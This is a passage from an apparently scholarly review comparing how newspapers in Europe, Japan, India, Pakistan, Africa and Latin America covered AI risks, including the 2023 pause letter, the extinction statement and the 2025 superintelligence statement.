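| *Público* (Portugal) | Misappropriation of content 24%; manipulation of public opinion 16% | 12% |
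| *Le Soir* (Belgium) | Manipulation of desires and feelings 13%; predominance of economic interests 13% | 8% |

"General disarray" is the category closest to catastrophic risk. It includes threats to human survival and comparisons with nuclear bombs, but also US-China rivalry and unease about the pace of change. The study gives *El País*'s figure for this category as 22% in one place and 25% in another. Dependence on foreign technology was not a leading risk in any of the four newspapers, although France has made technological sovereignty a political goal.

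González-Arias and López-García also sorted the people who raised these risks into seven groups:

- authors of the texts
- researchers and experts
- public institutions and international organisations
- politicians
- representatives of technology companies
- other news organisations and agencies
- other voices, such as readers and the Pope

Authors made 35% of the statements overall and 45% in *Público*. *Le Soir* relied most on experts (38%). Politicians made 17% of the statements in *Le Figaro* but none in *Le Soir*, and technology companies made 11% in *Le Figaro* but none in *Público*.

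González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts significantly influence how the press covers AI risks, but their study can't establish this because it uses only one newspaper per country. They suggest that *Le Figaro*'s concern with manipulation may reflect political polarisation in France or the newspaper's conservative outlook. Tsimpoukis's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss, since *Le Figaro* and *Le Monde* wrote about AI in different vocabularies in 2020–2022. The results for France might have been quite different if González-Arias and López-García had used *Le Monde*. *Le Figaro* also belongs to the Dassault group, whose defence business appears among the dominant actors in Tsimpoukis's study.

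One month is also too short a sample. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over its use of articles a few days before January, which probably explains some of *Público*'s interest in copyright. That month, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation among the greatest global risks. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also sets its Doomsday Clock in January, and one of *Público*'s statements about general disarray quotes the *Bulletin*'s executive chairman.

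The sample is also small. If the 271 statements were spread evenly, each newspaper would have about 68. A figure of 22% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and *Le Figaro*'s 2% would be one or two statements.

### Playing risk up and down in Spain

Existential risk was much more prominent in Spain in 2023. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,705 texts on AI published by six Spanish news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. It found 547 statements that used the word *riesgo* ("risk") and identified who or what was at risk. The largest group, 27.7%, concerned civilisation and humanity, compared with 26.5% for individuals and 17.9% for the economy.

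That is far above the 9% that Allaham and colleagues found for existential risks in English-language European articles on AI harms, but the Spanish category also includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns. The search word also affects the comparison, because Spanish articles about "existential risk" are much more likely to contain *riesgo* than those about job losses or deepfakes.

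Statements about risks to civilisation and humanity were also concentrated in a few months. They made up 39% of all risk statements in April, May and November 2023, and 18% in the other nine months combined. The figures for *El Confidencial* contain an error, since they list 111 passages with the word "risk" but count 282 of those as being about AI. This could affect the results because the outlet supplied more of the final statements than any other.

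Journalists and their outlets made up 28.6% of the voices, governments and regulators 25.6%, companies 21.5% and academics 15.9%. The public and charities together made up the remaining 8.4%. Company voices peaked in May, and government and regulator voices peaked in November.

Some people in these articles attacked the motives behind the warnings, suggesting that companies talk about a future apocalypse to distract politicians from regulating them now. One article speculated that Musk had signed the pause letter to gain time for his own AI company. Other people played down the danger itself. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, compared the fears with old panics about radio and the bicycle.

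García-Orosa and colleagues suggest that technology companies may be using warnings of existential risk to avoid regulation. The articles they quote show that newspapers printed this accusation, but not that it is true. The accusation is hard to test because a company that sincerely feared extinction might issue the same warnings. Some of the scepticism came from American coverage, since several of the quotations are from a *Wall Street Journal* article that *El Confidencial* published in Spanish.

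### Spanish coverage of the AI Act

Spanish newspapers rarely discussed sovereignty or extinction when they covered the AI Act. In *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026) started with 306 items that four newspapers published between January 2020 and August 2024, and assigned 58 thematic codes a total of 3,965 times.

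| Theme | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Risks in general | 488 |
| Human rights and European values | 450 |
| Data and privacy | 277 |
| Benefits and opportunities | 247 |
| Europe as a leading regulator | 176 |
| Corporate lobbying | 79 |
| Digital activism | 62 |
| Digital sovereignty | 40 |
| Existential and philosophical risks | 32 |

Rights, privacy and legal questions displaced catastrophe here. Sovereignty can't have done so, because it was nearly as rare. Three of the four newspapers, *El País*, *El Mundo* and *elDiario.es*, also appear in García-Orosa and colleagues' sample, where risks to civilisation and humanity came first. The contrast probably reflects the articles' subjects more than the newspapers' outlook, since a reporter covering a vote on facial recognition has little reason to mention extinction.

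Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez were surprised by how little they found on sovereignty. They think journalists may avoid the concept because nobody agrees on whether it belongs to citizens, companies, member states or the EU. The low count may also come from the coding. They say they identified sovereignty through references to the EU's pioneering role in regulation, yet they coded Europe's role as a leading regulator separately, in 176 passages, more than four times as often as sovereignty. If some of those passages were about resisting American companies, the table understates how common sovereignty was.

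The study also concludes that the newspapers favoured lobbyists over activists, though the difference between 79 and 62 is modest. More attention did not necessarily mean approval, since the newspapers often linked lobbying with obstacles to the law and with AI's risks. *elDiario.es* often quoted digital-rights groups directly, while *El Español* did not mention any.

### The Paris summit and dependence on American AI

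The summit series began at Bletchley with a meeting about safety, but the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025 centred on sovereignty and competitiveness. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted that the name had changed from "safety" to "action", which largely meant adopting AI. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "preserve our sovereignty". According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Macron used the summit to present a third way in AI governance, beyond American or Chinese leadership.

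MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025) that competition for investment had shaped the summit's discussions and that safety had become less prominent. Reporters who wrote about investment instead of catastrophe may therefore have been describing the summit accurately. As with the British summit, it is hard to separate journalists' priorities from the host's.

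The French public radio station France Inter, for example, devoted a day of programmes to AI. Radio France's announcement, *IA : il faut qu'on s'parle !* (2025), combined sovereignty, competitiveness and ethics by saying that Europe wanted to become a responsible technological leader in the face of growing American and Chinese power. It gave medicine, ecology, journalism and ethics as examples of AI's promises and challenges.

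Other French journalists were more sceptical of the government's account. The technology newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, described the summit as a vast operation to promote France, which dreamed of being a champion alongside the United States and China. A year later, the French business school École de guerre économique (2026) instead described it as defending a European vision of AI that was innovative, regulated and respectful of fundamental rights.

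The competitiveness frame also appeared outside European coverage. Coste's *13 February 2025* (2025), published on a French teaching website, presents two news reports from the summit side by side. *The Guardian* began with the American and British refusal to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *The New York Times* began with Vice President JD Vance telling Europeans that the United States would dominate the technology. A European editor could use Vance's speech to argue for independence from American AI, for faster growth or for both.

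European dependence became more concrete in 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model. A newspaper could report this as a sovereignty story, because European companies had lost access to a powerful security tool, or as a catastrophic risk story, because the same tool could help attackers break into hospitals and power grids. One article could easily cover both concerns.

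## Coverage in Japan, India, Africa and Latin America

Researchers know less about AI coverage in Japan, India, Africa and Latin America than in Europe, and much of what they know comes from English-language outlets. The best evidence is on Latin America, where *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compares Spanish- and English-language articles. Research on Japan uses Japanese-language newspapers, but it mostly measures how much they wrote about AI or how they covered a single policy. The largest comparisons that include India rely on its English-language press. For Africa, there are counts of English-language articles and a study of articles about AI in journalism.

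### Japanese newspapers

The English-language counts miss most of the Japanese press. The 104 members of the national newspaper association had a combined circulation of about 24.9 million in October 2025, according to Abe (阿部), in *2025年の新聞界*. The Reuters Institute puts the print circulation of *Nikkei*, the economic daily, at 1.3 million and that of the *Asahi* at ten times its 300,000 digital subscriptions, or about 3 million. The *Yomiuri* is larger. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues included none of these newspapers' Japanese-language articles.

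The volume of Japanese coverage is fairly well documented. Kawashima (2021), in *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, counted articles containing *jinkō chinō* ("artificial intelligence") in the *Yomiuri*, *Asahi* and *Nikkei* from 1956 to June 2020. Hardly any appeared before the mid-1980s. The numbers then rose, especially in *Nikkei*, while the economy was booming and the trade ministry was running a national project to build a "fifth-generation" computer. They fell from about 1989, rose sharply again from 2014 and peaked in 2018, far above the level of the 1980s.

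These counts don't show which dangers the newspapers reported, and they may not measure volume well in the later years because Kawashima's search leaves out articles that use only the abbreviation "AI". He tentatively attributes the fall after 2018 to a glut of coverage, but editors may also have stopped spelling out the term once readers knew the abbreviation.

Officials influenced some of the early optimism. Kawashima summarises Kabata's study of press coverage of the fifth-generation project. The project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted a machine for parallel logical inference, but the ministry, seeking a bigger budget, described a computer with eyes, ears and a mouth that would think like a person. Journalists repeated the description. In 2018, British newspapers got much of their optimism from companies in a similar way.

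The most recent coverage that researchers have analysed was also prompted by government policy. In 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved an AI Basic Plan, intended to make the country a leader in developing and using AI. In *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, Maruyama counted words in editorials about the plan. The editorials focused on national strategy, economic growth and geopolitical competition, but also repeatedly mentioned AI's risks and malicious use. Maruyama also used correspondence analysis, which places words that occur in similar texts near each other on a map. The main division was between promoting AI and managing its risks, and a lesser one was between the needs of industry and the rights and safety of individuals.

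This resembles the competitiveness frame, with regulation as a counterweight. It doesn't show that the editorial writers ignored catastrophe, because "malicious use" could mean biological weapons as well as fraud. An editorial on an industrial plan is also an unlikely place to discuss extinction, as is a Spanish report on the AI Act.

Japanese readers encountered at least some of the 2023 debate about AI's dangers. In *どのような文が一般社会とも共有されるのか？*, Chen and Hodošček (2026) compared 94,023 sentences from Japanese technical documents on AI with 3.9 million from the *Yomiuri* and *Asahi* of 2023. Sentences about AI's products, progress, risks and industrial uses tended to have close newspaper counterparts, while those about formulas and model training did not.

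One technical sentence, on whether AI could have emotions, matched a line from an *Asahi* interview with Geoffrey Hinton. The interview's headline called for international cooperation against AI's risks. Another technical sentence matched a reader's letter to the *Asahi* proposing that AI development follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people.

Chen and Hodošček did not count such articles, and they drew their newspaper sentences from the whole paper, including local news and sport. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, since even unrelated sentences score highly. A sentence about training a neural network scored 0.82 against one about baseball practice, while close matches score about 0.97.

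Nobody seems to have counted mentions of existential risk from AI in Japanese-language newspapers or on NHK, the public broadcaster, so the claim that such coverage is scarce is plausible but untested. A count would need carefully chosen search terms, because "existential risk" has several Japanese translations. *Sonbō risuku* means a risk to survival, while *jitsuzonteki risuku* sounds more like a problem in existentialist philosophy. A journalist might use neither term and simply write that AI could destroy humanity.

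### Japanese attitudes to robots

People who expect the Japanese press to be relaxed about AI often cite the country's affection for robots. Ueda and Kimura write in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* that the Japanese have always admired humanlike robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, whereas the Christian West believes that only humans have a mind or heart.

Newspaper coverage offers little support for this account. The *Astro Boy* television series was a hit in the 1960s, but according to Kawashima the press covered it mainly as part of a boom in animation and didn't use the term "artificial intelligence". Articles about robots became common only in the 1980s, when factories were installing them. Cyborgs are another staple of Japanese comics, yet none of the three newspapers mentioned them in more than 22 articles in any year.

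Surveys conflict on whether the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. In those reviewed in *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (De Boer, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), British respondents felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese ones did, but Japanese respondents worried more about robots' effects on society than Dutch or Chinese ones did. In a 2018 survey, 22% of people in Japan thought AI and robotics would create more jobs, almost the same as in the United States (23%) and far below China (65%).

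Animism, the belief that objects can have a spirit, is a popular explanation for Japanese attitudes toward AI. Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022), in *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, asked people in Japan and Sweden about animistic beliefs, fear of unemployment, the influence of films and animation, and their feelings about AI. The correlations between these attitudes were more similar than different in the two countries.

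Attitudes can also change faster than culture does. *人間の情報行動・情報空間とAI*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that concern about every AI risk on its list had risen since a survey for the 2024 fiscal year, including mistaking a sophisticated fake for the real thing, and that fewer people answered "don't know".

De Boer and colleagues also studied news, but only in English. They coded articles published between 2009 and 2018 about social robots, which are designed to interact with people, taking 30 each from *The Japan Times*, *China Daily*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. The tone was positive in 47 of 60 items from the Asian newspapers and 23 of 58 from the Western ones. Negative consequences for health or safety appeared in 5 of the Asian items and 20 of the Western ones.

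De Boer and colleagues probably swapped two columns in their figures for negative tone, because one table gives 40 negative items for the Western newspapers but the total in another implies only 18. After correction, 31% of items in the Western newspapers were negative, compared with 7% in the Asian ones, which is still a large difference.

Although the study's title says that "(even) Japan" is optimistic, the study doesn't report separate results for *The Japan Times* and *China Daily*. If all 30 *China Daily* items were positive, then 17 of the 30 from *The Japan Times* were, or 57%. The Western figure was 40%, and chance could easily produce that gap in such small samples. The codebook has no category for robots that escape human control, though the study begins by mentioning a supposed Western fear of being subdued by them.

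### English-language newspapers in India and Pakistan

English-language newspapers are probably a poor guide to what most Indians read about AI. Only about one in ten Indians said in the 2011 census that they spoke English, and Hindi dailies such as *Dainik Bhaskar* and *Dainik Jagran* outsell *The Times of India*. Yet the Indian articles in the six-country count by Allaham and colleagues came mostly from *The Times of India* and the broadcaster NDTV. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between British, Chinese and Indian newspapers to national context, but that context may vary widely within India, for example between a software engineer in Bengaluru and a farmer in Bihar.

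Readers of India's English-language newspapers tend to be richer and more urban, and more of them work in information technology, where AI both threatens and creates jobs. A Hindi newspaper in a small town might write more about voice-cloning scams, exams and government services. It might rarely mention extinction because it has no technology reporter, or mention it often because dramatic foreign stories are cheap to reprint. The English-language samples can't show which is true.

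To see how English and Hindi coverage differ in India, researchers could compare newspapers that share an owner. The publisher of *The Times of India* also owns the Hindi *Navbharat Times*, and *Hindustan Times* has a Hindi counterpart called *Hindustan*. Differences within each pair would be more likely to come from language and readership than from the owner's interests. A search would need both *kritrim buddhimatta*, the formal Hindi term for AI, and the English abbreviation in Hindi script, because the formal term alone could miss a lot of popular coverage.

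Pakistan is a useful comparison because its elite also reads the news in English. Abbas and Ashfaq (2025), in *Representations of AI in Pakistani Newspapers*, analysed opinion columns in *Dawn*, *Pakistan Today* and *The Nation* from January 2023 to January 2024, which included the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. The columns ranged from optimistic to cautious. The most common frames were AI's risks and rewards, and its role in education, followed by its role in the legal system.

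The "risks and rewards" frame is so broad that it could cover anything from plagiarism to human extinction. But at least one Pakistani columnist seems to have written about a catastrophic risk: the study cites a May 2023 column in *The Nation* on AI, 3D printing and non-proliferation. Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons, so a Pakistani journalist can write about AI and weapons of mass destruction as a regional problem.

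Opinion columns are better evidence of local views than agency reports, but some come from abroad. *Dawn*, for example, has reprinted a commentary on AI's risks from *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper. Abbas and Ashfaq chose their sample by judgement rather than at random, so their ranking of frames may not hold for all columns in these newspapers. It is even less likely to hold for Urdu newspapers and television, which reach far more Pakistanis.

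### African journalism about AI

Africa had the lowest regional share for existential risk in the 27-country study, but the study relied mostly on Nigerian and South African outlets for that region. It left out news in French, Arabic, Portuguese, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, as well as radio, an important source of news for people who don't buy newspapers or read news sites.

*Friends or Foes?* (Mohammed, Elega et al., 2024) covers a narrower subject, how Africa-focused articles present the use of AI in journalism. It draws on about four years of articles collected through Google News. The coverage was mostly positive but cautious. Ethical concerns came up often, and the articles presented AI's effect on news organisations' finances as small so far. The most prominent sources were industry professionals and technology experts.

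These results can't show how African journalists treat extinction, because articles about using ChatGPT in a newsroom wouldn't necessarily mention it. Some of the "Africa-focused" articles may also come from foreign outlets, since Google News includes foreign coverage of the continent. The frequent ethical concerns may partly reflect journalists' worries about their own profession, as Kast and Bürger suggested for Germany.

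The study is more informative about dependence on foreign technology. Mohammed and colleagues describe a shortage of usable African data, weak digital infrastructure and heavy reliance on foreign companies. As a result, AI models often fail to reflect African societies. More than 400 data scientists worked on one project to build data sets for languages such as Wolof, Hausa, Igbo and Kiswahili. Yet unease about the power of large technology companies appeared in a smaller portion of the articles.

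This dependence differs from the kind that worries European politicians. A French minister may want a French competitor to OpenAI, but a Hausa speaker may first want a model that understands Hausa. A researcher using a European codebook could easily classify an article about models that don't understand Hausa under bias or product quality, and might then conclude that African newspapers give little coverage to technological sovereignty.

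AI also depends on workers in poorer countries, where companies often outsource data labelling, the repetitive work of tagging examples for AI systems to learn from. The better-paid jobs stay in rich countries. Paganoni and Becerra note that news about AI and work often leaves out this division. They didn't study African outlets, though, and a Kenyan newspaper might cover Kenyan data labellers as an ordinary labour dispute.

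Coverage of AI in elections would need a separate study. Dubawa, a fact-checking organisation, would be a good starting point because it uses AI to check claims about politics and other subjects in Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone, Liberia and The Gambia. Reporting from those countries could show whether journalists present AI mainly as a source of fakes or as a tool for catching them.

### Spanish-language coverage in Latin America

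Paganoni and Becerra analysed 836 English-language articles from 12 outlets in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 826 Spanish-language articles from nine outlets in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. The English sample starts in October 2019 and the Spanish one in December 2020, and both end in July 2024. They took up to 100 articles from each outlet, so no single outlet dominates. A topic model produced 20 topics for each language, and they combined these into six narratives after reading representative articles.

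| Narrative | Main subjects | Difference between the languages |
|---|---|---|
| AI versus human | Machine and human intelligence; human extinction | Similar weight in both |
| Popularisation of AI | Chatbots, image generators, predictions | Chatbots and image generators more frequent in Spanish |
| Technology as business | Investment and competition between companies | No equivalent topics in Spanish |
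| Surveillance | Data collection, policing, cybercrime | Companies and police mostly in English; cybercrime in both |
| Data politics | Government policy, sustainability, US-China rivalry, European rules | Sustainability and US-China rivalry only in English; European rules more prominent in Spanish |
| The datafied society | Education, health, work | Education and labour more prominent in Spanish |

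The "AI versus human" narrative has similar weight in the English and Spanish samples, which is weak evidence that Spanish-language newspapers don't neglect extinction. It is weak because the narrative also includes articles on whether a machine could match the human brain or help people communicate with animals. Paganoni and Becerra don't give percentages. If the narrative made up 10% of both samples, articles on extinction could make up 7% of the English sample and 2% of the Spanish one.

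Differences in sampling could also hide a difference between English and Spanish coverage. The English articles came from a news database and a later manual search, while the Spanish ones came from the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories about AI and ChatGPT. The Spanish sample therefore probably has more articles from 2023 and 2024, when warnings of extinction were in the news. If so, Spanish-language newspapers could have given the subject less attention in any given month, even though it has the same overall weight in both samples.

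The English articles are also longer, averaging about 1,580 words compared with 875. If extinction took up the same share of the text in both languages, the average English article would have nearly twice as many words about it.

Spanish-language journalists may have written about US-China rivalry even though it doesn't appear as a separate topic, because a model with only 20 topics tends to merge smaller subjects into larger ones. But the rivalry was probably less prominent in Spanish coverage, which could affect how readers understand catastrophic risk. In the articles that Paganoni and Becerra discuss, the threat to humanity comes either from losing control of AI or from severe disruption as companies and countries compete. Readers who see little about the AI race have less reason to worry about that disruption.

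It isn't clear how much of the Spanish-language pattern is Latin American. *El País* and *20 Minutos* are from Spain, and given the limit of 100 articles per outlet, they supplied between 15% and 24% of the sample. They could account for much of the interest in European rules. Paganoni and Becerra suggest that the emphasis on labour may reflect job markets in countries such as Mexico and Argentina. But five of the eight Spanish-language headlines they quote come from Spain, including both of the headlines about AI and jobs.

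The three Latin American headlines are about domestic or everyday uses of AI. Chile's *La Tercera* reported on a government AI surveillance programme in 14 districts of the Santiago region. Mexico's *La Razón* reported outrage over an AI filter applied to the Virgin of Guadalupe, and Argentina's *Infobae* explained how to learn a language with AI. Three headlines are too few to represent the Latin American press, but they show that a story about AI can be local without involving catastrophe.

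Paganoni and Becerra found that Spanish-language articles about AI regulation usually concerned the European Union or the United States. They cite Sandoval's 2024 study of the Argentine press, which suggests that such coverage makes developed countries look like the places where decisions about innovation happen. Readers may then expect and demand less regulation at home.

This comparison excludes Brazilian newspapers because they publish in Portuguese. But the University of Manchester describes reporting in *Folha de S.Paulo*, and in one American and one Dutch newspaper, as more critical than the usual complaints about AI hype suggest.

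### Local urgency or foreign news

If journalists in these regions write little about extinction, they may find other risks more urgent or regard extinction as a foreign subject. They would probably focus on local harms instead if they found those more urgent. If they regard extinction as a foreign subject, it would probably appear mainly when a foreign scientist or executive talks about it, and rarely in editorials or reports on national policy.

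Some evidence supports urgency as an explanation. Labour and education are prominent in the Spanish-language sample, Pakistani columnists often wrote about schools and courts, and South African articles stood out in the six-country count for their coverage of socioeconomic harms. However, some local harms get less attention than one might expect. News about AI and jobs often leaves out data labelling, and relatively few of the Africa-focused articles on journalism raised the power of foreign technology companies.

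AI could help to ease Japan's labour shortage, which may be the country's most urgent problem. Chen and Hodošček found that sentences about population decline and labour shortages in technical documents were especially likely to closely resemble sentences in newspapers. One of the technical documents describes strong hopes that AI will relieve overworked staff in industries that can't find enough people. The shortage gives journalists more reason to ask how soon AI will arrive, and perhaps less reason to ask whether anyone should slow it down.

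The evidence that journalists treat AI as a foreign subject is a little more direct, though none of it measures extinction coverage. Sandoval describes the habit in Argentina, and Japanese newspapers have treated another technological danger, fake news, similarly. Cheng (2023), in *News on Fake News*, analysed 1,624 articles that the four largest Japanese national newspapers published between 2016 and 2021. One of the two frames presented fake news mainly as an American political issue centred on President Trump, although false stories can also spread in Japanese.

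The two explanations can also reinforce each other. An editor in Buenos Aires can send a reporter to a factory that is replacing workers with AI, but may have only an agency report from California about extinction. The factory story will seem more urgent partly because it is easier to cover. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to record which country each warning comes from and whether the newspaper's own staff wrote the story.

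By 2025, according to Abe, fake news and online abuse had become a domestic problem in Japan as more people relied on social media for information, including about elections. Newspapers had reconsidered how they covered campaigns. AI risk could become a local story through a loss of control short of extinction, for example if an AI agent shut down a hospital in Osaka or a bank in Lagos. A respected local scientist could also make it a domestic issue, as Martin Rees did in Britain.

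## How the 2023 warnings and their vocabulary reached different national presses

Researchers could test whether journalists treat extinction as a foreign subject by following one foreign warning, such as an open letter, through the newspapers of several countries. The journalists would all be covering the same text, so differences between their reports would come from what they selected and how they framed it. In a comparison of all AI news, differences could also come from what happened in each country.

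Researchers already use this design for disasters and terrorist attacks. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) matched reports of the same event from different countries, then tested whether 47 characteristics of those countries explained the amount of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg earlier found that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media.

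Journalists "domesticate" a global event when they report it from a national point of view, and they can do this even with a letter about AI, which has no location or death toll. *Machine Learning meets Data-Driven Journalism* (2016) gives the example of national media's very different coverage of TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union.

Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison for the 2023 AI warnings. The nearest study, *An Alien in the Newsroom*, uses headlines from five countries that span both warnings, but it doesn't analyse either separately. Its public data include the date of every headline, so it would be fairly easy to extract those from the days after the pause letter. GPT-4o's answers on escape from human control would be more useful here than the overall anxiety score. The sample has only two days of headlines for the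 extinction statement.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If the developers didn't agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic material and liability for harm caused by AI.

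The best-known signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The letter's signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate all jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two questions clearly concern catastrophe, so a newspaper could accurately present the letter as a story about disinformation, work or the end of humanity.

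The signatories were also divided. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk, but many, like the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, worried far more about present-day problems.

The extinction statement gave journalists much less to choose from. In its single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement mentions no other danger from AI and calls for no particular law, deadline or pause. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some professors at Chinese universities, but not Meta's leaders.

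The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but much of the coverage came a week later. The Future of Life Institute had sent the letter out under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media too early. People also added false signatures before the official release, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). A study that compared only the first day's reports could mistake late coverage for a lack of interest. Researchers would also need to count the newspapers that ignored the letter, since a collection of reports about it leaves them out.

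### Nine early reports

Nine early reports from the United States, Germany, Bangladesh and Egypt illustrate what a proper study might find. They don't measure how national coverage differs, because the selection is arbitrary and includes no newspaper from Britain, France, China or Japan. The comparison also relies mainly on headlines and opening paragraphs.

Four of the reports concern the pause letter. The headline in the American magazine *Fortune* (2023) began with Musk and Wozniak and called the pause a six-month "ban". The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* also named Musk in its headline, which was a call for developers to stop building even bigger AIs. The article beneath it, *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen*, explained that the signatories wanted an interruption of at least six months and did not object to AI development in general. Translation need not explain the German headline, since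 *Fortune* made a similar change in English.

The introduction to the article, in the business section of one of Germany's most influential newspapers, quoted the letter's question about losing control of our civilisation. German coverage in general paid little attention to that risk. The article then printed all four of the letter's questions, including those about jobs and propaganda. It quoted only the letter's signatories and listed three of their seven proposals for governing AI. Its German angle was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that was developing similar language models.

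Two other German outlets chose different angles. The public broadcaster DW, writing in English, connected the letter with British and European attempts to regulate AI and reported, citing the EU's transparency register, that Musk was the institute's main funder. The trade site All About Industries opened by asking whether we were witnessing the birth of Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. A comparison that used only one report per country could have taken any of these three as the German view.

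Newspapers could also have given the story a domestic angle through a local signatory. The institute's May 2023 list of prominent signatories includes Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers in Paris, Zeng Yi in Beijing and professors in Aachen and Tübingen, but nobody at an institution in Japan, India or Brazil. A reporter in Paris could have called a French signatory, while one in Tokyo would probably have had to rely on foreign signatories or find a local expert who hadn't signed. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* didn't name either of the German professors, but they may not have signed by then.

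First-day reports on the letter also miss the reaction to it. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that some researchers cited in the letter had distanced themselves from it. Critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of immediate problems such as racist and sexist bias. A newspaper that first covered the letter that day could have presented it as a dispute among experts.

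The other five reports concern the extinction statement. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in *The New York Times*, opened with a warning from industry leaders. O'Brien's Associated Press report put scientists first and mentioned worries about AI systems "running wild". The other three are DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* in Bangladesh's The Business Standard, and *Intelligence artificielle* in Le Progrès Égyptien, a French-language newspaper in Egypt. The table compares the headlines and openings of four of these reports with the press release.

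| Source | Who warns, in the headline | The danger, in the headline or opening |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety press release | Top AI scientists | Extinction, on a scale with nuclear war |
| Roose, *The New York Times* | Industry leaders | An "existential threat to humanity" |
| DW | Top AI executives | The "risk of extinction" |
| The Business Standard | Experts | Extinction, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
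| Le Progrès Égyptien | Experts | Threats of "extinction" to humanity |

The four reports describe the danger in nearly the same way, as expected with such a short statement. They differ more in whom they present as giving the warning, and none of their headlines used the press release's word, "scientists". This matters because readers may accept an expert's warning but suspect an executive of advertising. The American and German headlines featured business figures, while the other two featured experts. That looks like a contrast between rich and poor countries, but it could just reflect how four editors shortened the same list.

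### Inevitability in three newspapers

João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. Their study is the best evidence on how newspapers in different languages covered this period. They looked for recurring ways of presenting AI, so the study can show that all three newspapers used an idea, but not whether they used it equally often.

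Magalhães and Smit call the main theme of the coverage "open-ended technological inevitability", because governments, companies, experts and citizens are still fighting over how AI will transform society. According to the University of Manchester, they describe the coverage as a "mediated technological drama" that journalists take part in as well as narrate. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

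The nuclear comparison could have come from the extinction statement, which makes it explicitly, but it is obvious enough that a Dutch or Brazilian columnist could have made it independently. The study's period begins almost three years before the statement, so the dates of the comparisons would help show which explanation is right. If the comparison was already common in *Folha* in 2021, the statement can't have introduced it, but if most examples appeared in June 2023 and quoted a signatory, the statement probably encouraged them.

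Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who advocate radical resistance. The pause letter was an obvious opportunity to do so, because its signatories thought that developers could stop. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that development was still moving ahead rapidly, although the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Newspapers that in 2023 described the race as hard to stop were therefore accurate, and the criticism is stronger against those that never mentioned that anyone wanted to stop it.

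### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date on the institute's website, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

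The signatories make this a good test of domestication. They include Hinton and Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the Turkish-American economist Daron Acemoğlu and the American right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. If journalists mainly look for a local angle, Robinson should come first in Dublin, Benanti in Rome and Acemoğlu in Istanbul, whereas a preference for celebrities should put Prince Harry first nearly everywhere. Bloomberg, an American news organisation, named the prince first in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

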